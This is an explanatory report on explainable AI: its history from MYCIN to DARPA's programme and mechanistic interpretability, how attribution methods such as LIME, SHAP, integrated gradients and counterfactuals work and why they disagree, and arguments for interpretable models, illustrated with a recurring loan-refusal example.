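# Explainable AI: Progress, Open Problems and What Growing Academic and Industry Interest Shows

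## What is explainable AI, and how did it become a research field?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Interest in it grew as AI moved from hand-written rules to models that learn from data. A learned model can be very accurate, but it consists of a large collection of numbers, and even its developers cannot tell from them why it produced a given output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's general goal as making certain aspects of a system understandable to humans, who may be developers, designers, regulators or members of the public.

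Those audiences want different things. Suppose a bank uses a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, to decide on loans. When a woman applies, the network takes in her income, debts, years in her current job, number of missed payments and postcode, and returns an estimated 31 per cent chance that she will not repay. The bank lends only when that figure is below 25 per cent, so it refuses her.

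The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether the bank had its facts right and what she could change before applying again. The bank's engineer cares less about one case than about whether the network has learned an accident of its training data, such as a code that one branch enters differently from the rest, and how to repair it. The regulator looks at thousands of applications together and asks whether people with the same finances get different answers because a postcode stands in for ethnicity. A table of refusal rates by neighbourhood would help the regulator but give the applicant nothing to act on. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek from the US defence research agency DARPA, divides the audience similarly: developers use explanations to refine a system, end users to make and justify decisions, and regulators to check that its patterns of decision are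 defensible.

### Basic terms

An input feature is one item of the data that a model receives, such as income or postcode. The bank's network is a black box because people can see the input features and the resulting 31 per cent, but cannot follow how the network gets from one to the other. Each layer of the network turns the application into a list of numbers, called the activation at that layer. The engineer can print the whole list, so nothing is secret, but an entry such as 0.7 has no label to show what it means. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that opacity depends on who is looking, so a model can be clear to its developers and a black box to everyone else.

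The bank could replace the network with an interpretable model, one built so that a person can follow its decision rule directly. For example, a points table could start each applicant at 100, subtract 20 for each missed payment and 10 for a short time in the job, and refuse anyone who ends below 60. Or the bank could keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Such a method might show that missed payments contributed most to the refusal.

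Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible to the degree that it seems convincing to a person. Suppose an applicant is refused credit because of her postcode, but the explanation she receives is "missed payments". That explanation is plausible, because everyone expects missed payments to matter, but it is unfaithful. She could spend two years repairing her record and be refused again. She couldn't detect the mistake beforehand, because she can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. A full printout of the network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't convince anyone.

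Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a long dispute among language model researchers, partly over whether an unfaithful account counts as an explanation at all. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a post-hoc explanation matched the network completely, people could use it to follow the network, which would then no longer be a black box. By this argument, any post-hoc explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

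That argument is weaker than it seems, because a summary can leave out detail without being wrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a theory of causal abstraction in which a coarse causal model can faithfully simplify a finer one. The part about unknown faithfulness is harder to answer. Reading the sentence "missed payments contributed most" doesn't show whether it is correct, so somebody has to test it against the network.

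### Explanation in expert systems

The earliest automatic explanations hardly had this problem. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. During a consultation it displayed questions, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows what happened when the doctor typed WHY instead of answering. The program printed the rule it was using, which said that, given the organism's recorded staining, shape and need for oxygen, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the larger goal that the rule served.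 Typing HOW displayed the grounds for each fact, but if the doctor had entered the fact, the program printed "You said so" and gave no further grounds.

The facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by project members, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then saw that a doctor could use the same display in English. The group's later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA, cites a ranking of fifteen abilities that shows this preference even more strongly, with explaining decisions to physicians in first place and never making an incorrect diagnosis in fourteenth.

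MYCIN's explanations were faithful, because they showed the rule that the program had applied, but they still left people dissatisfied. Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, gives an example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline". The drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but MYCIN could only print the rule, because nobody had put the reason into the rule base. The order of its questions was often just as uninformative, since the program tried rules in the order their authors had entered them. The bank's points table would have the same limit, because it shows the applicant that a missed payment loses 20 points but not why the figure is 20.

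Critics of these systems said they relied on the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that summarizing a program's inner workings is enough to make someone understand it. Systems built in the later 1980s tried to fit explanations to the person asking, and many became tutoring programs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that research on explanation then declined and continued mainly in a few specialist areas of AI. One of these areas produced an early use of the current name. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) described a US Army training game whose "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature let a player click on a simulated soldier after a mission and ask about his platoon's behaviour. They cited MYCIN as a model.

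### DARPA's programme and the post-hoc wave

By the mid-2010s, the most successful AI systems no longer contained explicit rules that people could read, so DARPA drew up a research programme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016, listed questions that users of current systems could not get answered, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million each per year. Work began in May 2017 with eleven development teams and a separate team studying the psychology of explanation, and ended in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

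Gunning and Aha describe three strategies in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks so that they learn more recognisable patterns, or training a second network to write explanations, much as existing networks wrote captions for images. The second strategy, interpretable models, meant looking for learning methods whose results have a structure people can follow. "Model induction" meant experimenting with a finished black box from outside and inferring a simpler model that behaves approximately like it. DARPA wanted all the teams to judge explanations by whether users were satisfied, could predict the system's behaviour, did their task better and trusted the system to the right degree.

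The people in question were those who use an AI system and make later decisions with its help. Gunning and Aha's examples are an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data system and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. A loan officer fits this description much better than the refused applicant, who neither uses the system nor has later decisions to make with it.

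In 2016 the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Afroogh and colleagues read it as establishing a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and they say this made explainability a matter of compliance for companies well outside defence.

A wave of post-hoc methods followed. The best known are LIME and SHAP, which score the input features behind a single output, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that influenced its classification. Afroogh and colleagues hold DARPA largely responsible for the wave and say that its programme funded LIME. Gunning and Aha, who managed the programme, instead cite LIME as an example of the promising outside research that DARPA drew on for its strategies, and they list interpretable models as an equal part of the plan. DARPA certainly funded the field and brought its existing name into wide use. Convenience probably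 contributed at least as much to the success of post-hoc methods, because a bank, for example, can apply one to its existing network without rebuilding it.

### A second community

As these methods spread, another group of researchers grew dissatisfied with them. In image recognition, then the centre of machine learning, the usual explanation was a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the output. By 2020, several studies had cast doubt on these maps. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of online articles about the inner parts of an image network. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he has since confirmed he chose the term to distinguish the work from saliency methods.

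Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its parts. Its practitioners compare it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. An early result concerns how language models predict B after reading the sequence ABABA. Researchers traced the prediction to two components that work together, one that looks back for an earlier A and another that picks up what came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this explains only part of the route from input to output, because it leaves open how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

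DARPA wanted explanations that would help end users with a task, while the mechanistic researchers wanted to understand what the network does and explain it to other researchers, even if the answer meant nothing to a loan applicant. Many of them had come from outside machine learning because they worried that advanced language models could threaten human survival and believed that understanding the models better would lower the risk. A score for each input feature is of little use for that purpose, since it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

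When the group turned from images to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had been examining the insides of language networks since about 2016 and had held a workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums until 2023. They often did not cite the earlier work, and NLP researchers publicly complained that they were reinventing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose earlier papers come from the NLP side, think the split led to duplicated effort. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits the clash with pushing both groups to re-examine and combine their methods.

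### Inconsistent names and four families of method

The field's vocabulary still reflects this history. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it cared about the psychology of the person receiving the explanation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished more sharply between interpretable models, which are designed to be understood, and black boxes, which people can only explain. Afroogh and colleagues keep a version of this distinction, while Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that machine learning researchers have mostly dropped it. Longo and colleagues avoid the word "interpretability" altogether because other authors use it in too many senses. Saphra and Wiegreffe also count four uses of "mechanistic", from a strict claim about causes inside a network to a loose label for anyone who studies how language models work. They say that NLP researchers increasingly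 embrace the word, but *Unboxing the Black Box* finds that academics have not widely adopted it.

In this report, "explainable AI" means the whole field, including the mechanistic work. "Interpretable" describes only a model whose decision rule a person can follow directly. The established term "mechanistic interpretability" refers to the aim of the research, regardless of which community carried it out.

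The methods fall into four families, and the bank could try any of them. It could score the inputs and tell the applicant how much her missed payments or her postcode added to the 31 per cent. It could build an interpretable model, such as the points table, which needs no separate explanation. Its engineer could search the network's activations for a pattern that represents, say, a history of missed payments, then alter that pattern to see whether the score changes. Or the bank could produce explanations in words, by having a language model write out reasons for its own answer or by using a tool that translates activations into sentences. The loan officer would find these sentences much the easiest to read, which makes them more plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

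## How are single decisions explained, and why do the methods disagree?

The refused loan applicant wants to know why the bank's network put her chance of not repaying at 31 per cent. The usual answer is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 70.6 per cent used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques among them. A counterfactual explanation instead gives her the smallest change to her application that would have changed the decision.

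Each of these methods requires the analyst to make a choice that cannot be determined from the network. Two analysts who choose differently can give the applicant different explanations of the same refusal without either making a mistake.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It rests on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it many times. For the applicant, it would work like this:

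1. The analyst generates several thousand variants of her application, with a little more income, one missed payment fewer, and so on.
2. The network produces an estimate for each variant.
3. Each variant receives a weight according to how close it is to the real application. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real application and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
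4. The analyst fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to the network's estimates, so that errors on nearby variants count most.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. For text, the variants leave out words, and for images, they grey out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that was 94 per cent accurate at sorting messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure did not show. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost always in the "Atheism" group.

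The analyst is free to choose which variants count as near. Suppose the network's estimate of risk falls steeply as income rises to £32,000 and then stays level, and an applicant earns £35,000. If only variants within about £1,000 of her income carry much weight, the fitted line is flat and income scores zero. If variants £10,000 away also count, the line slopes and income becomes one of the main factors. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and showing users the result. That would reveal a poor fit, but it wouldn't establish that the analyst chose the right neighbourhood.

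The variants are also random, so a second run can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook this uncertainty. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), Slack and colleagues added an estimate of it to each LIME score. They then hid the highest-scoring parts of images of handwritten digits and asked 31 people to guess the digits. People guessed wrong 30.7 per cent of the time when the researchers had picked the most certain explanations, and 25.7 per cent with ordinary LIME. The more certain explanations had therefore identified parts of the image that were somewhat more informative to people, though the network may depend on different parts.

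### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built the explanation software SHAP on this idea in 2017. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for one person and its average output.

Suppose the bank's network gives an average estimate of 20 per cent. Before anyone knows anything about the applicant, 20 per cent is the best guess. The analyst then reveals her features one at a time, and each moves the guess until it reaches 31. How far a feature moves the guess depends on which features came before it, so the Shapley value averages its effect over every possible order:

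$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, S is a set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the expected output when only those are known. The bracket is what feature i adds, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The scores always sum to the gap, here 11 percentage points. An exact calculation requires v for every possible set of features, 128 sets for seven features and more than a billion for thirty, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

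Shapley's method is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never adds anything. But these conditions apply to the game, and somebody must first turn the model into a game by defining v. The bank's network can't run without an income figure, so when income is "unknown", the analyst has to make a hidden choice about which figure to fill in.

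One option ignores correlations between features and fills in missing values from other applicants chosen at random. The other uses those correlations by borrowing values only from applicants who share the features already revealed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that SHAP's original theory called for the second method, while its software used the first as an easier approximation.

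### Two features that are always equal

In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' scores must add up to the difference, 0.5.

| Features revealed | Expected output, filling in independently | Expected output, filling in from the correlation |
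|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling-in, feature 1 adds 0.5 whether the analyst reveals it first or second, and feature 2 adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. With correlation-based filling-in, the first feature revealed adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, because the analyst can infer the second feature's value from the first. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.25.

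Both pairs sum to 0.5 and both are correct. The independent version measures what the model uses in its calculation, and the correlation-based version measures what an observer can learn about the output from each feature. The two can differ even when the features are imperfectly correlated. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) includes a noisy variant of the example. If the features match nine times in ten, the correlation-based scores are 0.3 and 0.2. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the two versions give the same scores when features are uncorrelated, but income, debts and postcode rarely are.

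Janzing and colleagues consider the independent version right because a feature that the model ignores should score zero. A regulator might still prefer the correlation-based version. If feature 1 is a postcode and feature 2 is ethnicity, she could see from ethnicity's correlation-based score of 0.25 that the bank's decisions are correlated with ethnicity, even though the network ignores it.

Independent filling-in also has a drawback, because it runs the model on the input (1,0), a combination that never occurs. This is harmless when the model is a known formula, but a trained network has had no such input in its training data, so its output there depends largely on incidental details of training. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a third feature that is always the product of the first two. Changing only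 one of the three produces data that could not exist, so the explanation partly reflects the model's outputs on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. For the applicant on £35,000 in the LIME example, the gradient for income is zero, because the risk curve is level there, even though her income did a lot to bring the estimate down. In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a route from a reference input, called the baseline, to the real one:

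$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The real input is x and the baseline is x′. As α rises from 0 to 1, the model's input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's total change. The scores for all features add up to the difference between the model's outputs at x and x′. Software approximates the integral with a sum over twenty to more than a thousand steps. The method requires a model with usable gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for decision trees.

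The scores depend on a hidden choice of baseline. If a model multiplies two features and the input is (1,1), a baseline of (0,0) gives each feature a score of 0.5. A baseline of (0,1) gives the first feature 1 and the second 0, because only the first differs from its baseline value. For images, analysts often use an all-black baseline, which gives every black pixel a score of zero however much the network depends on it. The route from the baseline to the input is also a choice, although Janzing and colleagues cite a theorem that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features alike.

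### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it or get a different one next time, and that she can do all this without learning how the model works. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

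As an optimisation problem, the task is to find the change δ with the lowest cost θ(δ) for which the model h gives the desired decision y:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \theta(\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x\oplus\delta)=y$$

The symbol ⊕ means applying the change to the original input x. For the refused applicant, the search is for the smallest change that lowers her 31 per cent to below the bank's limit of 25 per cent.

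A counterfactual explanation depends on how the size of a change is measured. An applicant might have been accepted with £4,000 more income, or with two more years in her current job. Which change is smaller depends on how many pounds of income are treated as equal to a year in the job. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly for what those people can realistically change.

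Their definition also holds every other feature constant, but in practice changing one feature may change others. If the applicant raises her income by moving to a better-paid job, her years in the current job fall to zero, and the network may reject her again. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together. Other researchers build cause and effect into the search, but this requires a causal model of applicants' lives, which banks seldom have.

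### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought raw scores could not be compared between methods, so they counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked features differently or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

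The researchers then measured how much the methods disagreed on four datasets, using eight models and six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so features high on one list tended to be low on the other. In news texts, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words at the same rank. For images, agreement varied with whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP, scoring the same large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, scoring single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

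On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, which is what one would expect if they measure different things. For example, if a model adds 20 points of risk for each missed payment, the score of an applicant who has missed none is highly sensitive to missed payments, but they have contributed nothing to it compared with a baseline of zero. The methods can therefore give different answers without contradicting each other, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

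People who have to act on conflicting explanations can't easily tell which to rely on. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and why. A third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and nearly another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition. Judging by intuition could favour a plausible explanation over one that is faithful to the model. Of 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, seven used rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper reports the first two groups together as 86 per cent, but this represents only 12 people.

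Krishna and colleagues also cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME and SHAP explanations can be unstable and that adversaries can manipulate them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give similar attributions. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

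### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only the attribution scores can tell how the model's output would respond to a change in one feature. An applicant needs to know that response before she tries to raise her income, as does an engineer checking whether a network depends on a watermark in an X-ray.

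Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a model uses only one feature, income. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the gap between the applicant's estimate and the average, which is 11 points in her case. Two networks could both give her an estimate of 31 per cent, even if the estimate falls as income rises in one network and increases in the other. Income scores 11 in both, so she can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

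Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any behaviour near the applicant's input and any score whatever, there is a model with that behaviour and that score, because one can adjust the model far away from her until the score comes out as required. Suppose a person uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. The theorem states that

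$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the person's value and that some of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood she asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near her with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

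The guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, so the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed features by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

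Despite these theorems, the scores do reveal the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. Most importantly, the theorems limit what a person can learn from the scores alone, so the bank can still test the effect of income by running its network again with a different value. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output changes gradually, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a given size more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

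### Shapley scores since 2025

*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) raise another objection to Shapley scores. They construct models in which the only feature that matters to an output scores zero, while irrelevant features get nonzero scores. One such small model has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 0 when feature 2 is 1, and 4 when feature 2 is 0.

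For the input (1,1), feature 1 guarantees the output by itself, yet its Shapley score is 0, while feature 2 scores −0.5. Revealing feature 1 first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and revealing it after feature 2 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the two effects cancel. *Null importance* (2026) concludes more generally that a zero score does not imply zero contribution, and that its meaning depends on the definition of v. These examples prove that misleading scores are possible, but they don't show how common such scores are. Calling the scores misleading also assumes that a feature is important if it guarantees an output, whereas Shapley values measure a feature's average effect on the expected output.

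*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that SHAP explanations also depend on how the data is recorded. For example, the same person's age can be recorded in years or as an age band.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what happens when a company retrains its model. In the example of the two equal features, a model that returned feature 2 would make the same predictions on all real data, and training could produce either one. If retraining produced the other model, the scores with independent filling-in would change from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5. Caraker and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

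Their results concern a feature's importance across a whole dataset, but a lender that ranks its reasons for refusing an applicant faces a similar risk. They recommend averaging the importance scores from at least 25 retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The average is steadier, but it describes what training tends to produce rather than the specific network that refused the applicant.

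### Choosing the question first

Defenders of these methods accept most of these criticisms but blame the way people use the methods. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither way of filling in missing values is right in general. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley score and set them to the average one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from the version that treats features as independent. In a second test, they simulated patients' drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The correlation-based version recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit to informative genes that the model had not used.

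The loan result is less general than it looks because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear on the scale the researchers used (log odds). In a linear model, a feature's independent Shapley score is exactly the amount by which the output changes when that feature moves to its average, so the independent version was almost certain to perform better. Bilodeau and colleagues also exempt this case, and their experiments suggest that the scores would be less reliable for the bank's network. A useful explanation therefore requires both a stated question and a check that the method answers it for the model being explained.

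In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for reporting assumptions such as the baseline and how missing values are filled in. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, traces the field's disagreements to its neglect of causal models and argues that only the true causal model can give complete answers. He concedes that such a model is hard to obtain, so a checklist is more practical for now.

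Counterfactual explanations have the advantage of an unusually clear objective. If the bank tells the applicant that £4,000 more income would have changed the decision, anyone with access to the network can check this by entering the new figure. There is no comparable single test for the claim that income contributed four points. However, the check applies only to the current network, which the bank may have retrained by the time she applies again.

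Finding the smallest change that works can be hard, even though checking whether a given change works is easy. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. A fast algorithm can find the closest counterfactual for a decision tree or a linear rule such as the bank's points table. For ordinary neural networks and large collections of trees, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

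Finding even a nearly smallest change is hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved that, under the same belief, no fast algorithm can guarantee a change within even an exponentially large factor of the smallest one. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and collections of trees, when the inputs are yes-or-no features. Continuous features such as income remain largely unexplored. Artelt and colleagues also acknowledge that imperfect search methods often find useful counterfactuals.

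The hardness also matters less when the explanation has to be short. If an application consists of 40 yes-or-no features and the applicant can change at most three, the bank can run its network on all 10,700 possible combinations of changes. If none leads to approval, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that changing three or fewer answers would not have been enough.

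## Can models be built so that they need no separate explanation?

The methods in the previous section all produce post-hoc explanations of a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice should build interpretable models instead, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices. With the bank's points table, for example, nobody has to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

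According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), machine learning developed through low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. In a high-stakes decision, even one wrong answer can be unacceptable, yet most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Rudin argues that for many high-stakes problems a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, contrary to the usual worry, and she and her collaborators have tried to prove it.

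### Rashomon sets

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If F is a class of models, L(f) is the error of model f on the data and f* is the best model in the class, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

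$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large Rashomon set (the models nearly as accurate as the best one) must contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the argument geometrically. It represents each model as a point, with similar outputs placing models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the Rashomon set, the complex model at its centre has a simple model near it that is also inside the ball, and therefore in the set. If four separate balls fit, the set contains at least four simple models.

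The proof depends on how closely simple models can approximate complex ones, and it uses "simple" in a mathematical sense. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of a lower-degree polynomial, which a loan officer might still be unable to follow. Even when a simple model is known to exist, finding it can be hard.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an easy way to judge whether searching for an interpretable model is worthwhile. The analyst trains several very different kinds of model, and if they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

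Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. She says in an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a complex model. Two loan applicants with identical finances may have different outcomes because one falls ill, and no model can learn that from their applications. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 past loans, the bank's network classifies 800 correctly and a points table classifies 795 correctly. A difference of five loans could easily be chance, so the data give the bank no good reason to prefer the network.

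A large Rashomon set also creates a problem that interpretable models don't solve. If many models are equally accurate, the refused applicant would probably have been accepted under some of them. The points table would accurately show her why the bank refused her, but not why it chose that table over an equally accurate one.

### Three interpretable designs

A scoring system such as the points table adds up a few whole numbers. An additive model is more flexible, because each feature contributes through a curve of its own. For the bank, a model with three terms could be

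$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.6+f_1(\text{income})+f_2(\text{missed payments})+f_3(\text{years in job})$$

where p is the chance of not repaying. Suppose the refused applicant's income contributes −0.3, her two missed payments +0.9 and her short time in the job +0.2. The total is −0.8, which corresponds to her 31 per cent. If the curve for missed payments gives +0.5 for one missed payment, the total would have been −1.2, or 23 per cent, and the bank would have lent to her. If the income curve is flat above £32,000, she can see that earning more wouldn't help, which a single attribution score could not tell her.

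The model is limited because each curve depends on only one feature. If missed payments matter more for people on low incomes, the bank must add a term for missed payments and income together. A person can't follow a model with hundreds of such terms.

A concept bottleneck model suits inputs that have no ready-made features, such as a year of bank statements. One part of the model turns the statements into scores for concepts that people have named, perhaps "irregular income" and "rising debts". A second part, often a weighted sum, calculates the risk from those scores alone. People must label the training examples with the concepts as well as the outcome. A loan officer who knows that the applicant does seasonal work can lower the score for "irregular income" and see how the estimated risk changes. She can follow how the second part calculates the risk, but not how the first part, usually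 an ordinary neural network, produces the scores.

A prototype model explains a decision by comparing the case with typical ones. During training it learns a set of prototypes, each standing for a group of similar examples, and it bases its output on how closely a new case resembles them. The refused applicant might resemble one group with weight 0.6 and another with weight 0.4. If 41 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second failed to repay, the estimated risk of default is 0.6 × 41 + 0.4 × 16 = 31 per cent. The arithmetic is easy to check, but a network usually calculates the resemblance from its activations, so two cases it treats as alike may not look alike to a person.

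### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Rudin told Scallan that she changed her mind about black boxes while working on New York's power grid with the utility Con Edison. The data included barely readable trouble tickets and cable records from the 1880s, and a black box trained on them recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes.

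She gives no figures, and some of the gain probably came from corrected data, which might have helped a black box too. But the engineers found the errors because they could read the model, and an accuracy comparison on a fixed dataset would not measure this benefit.

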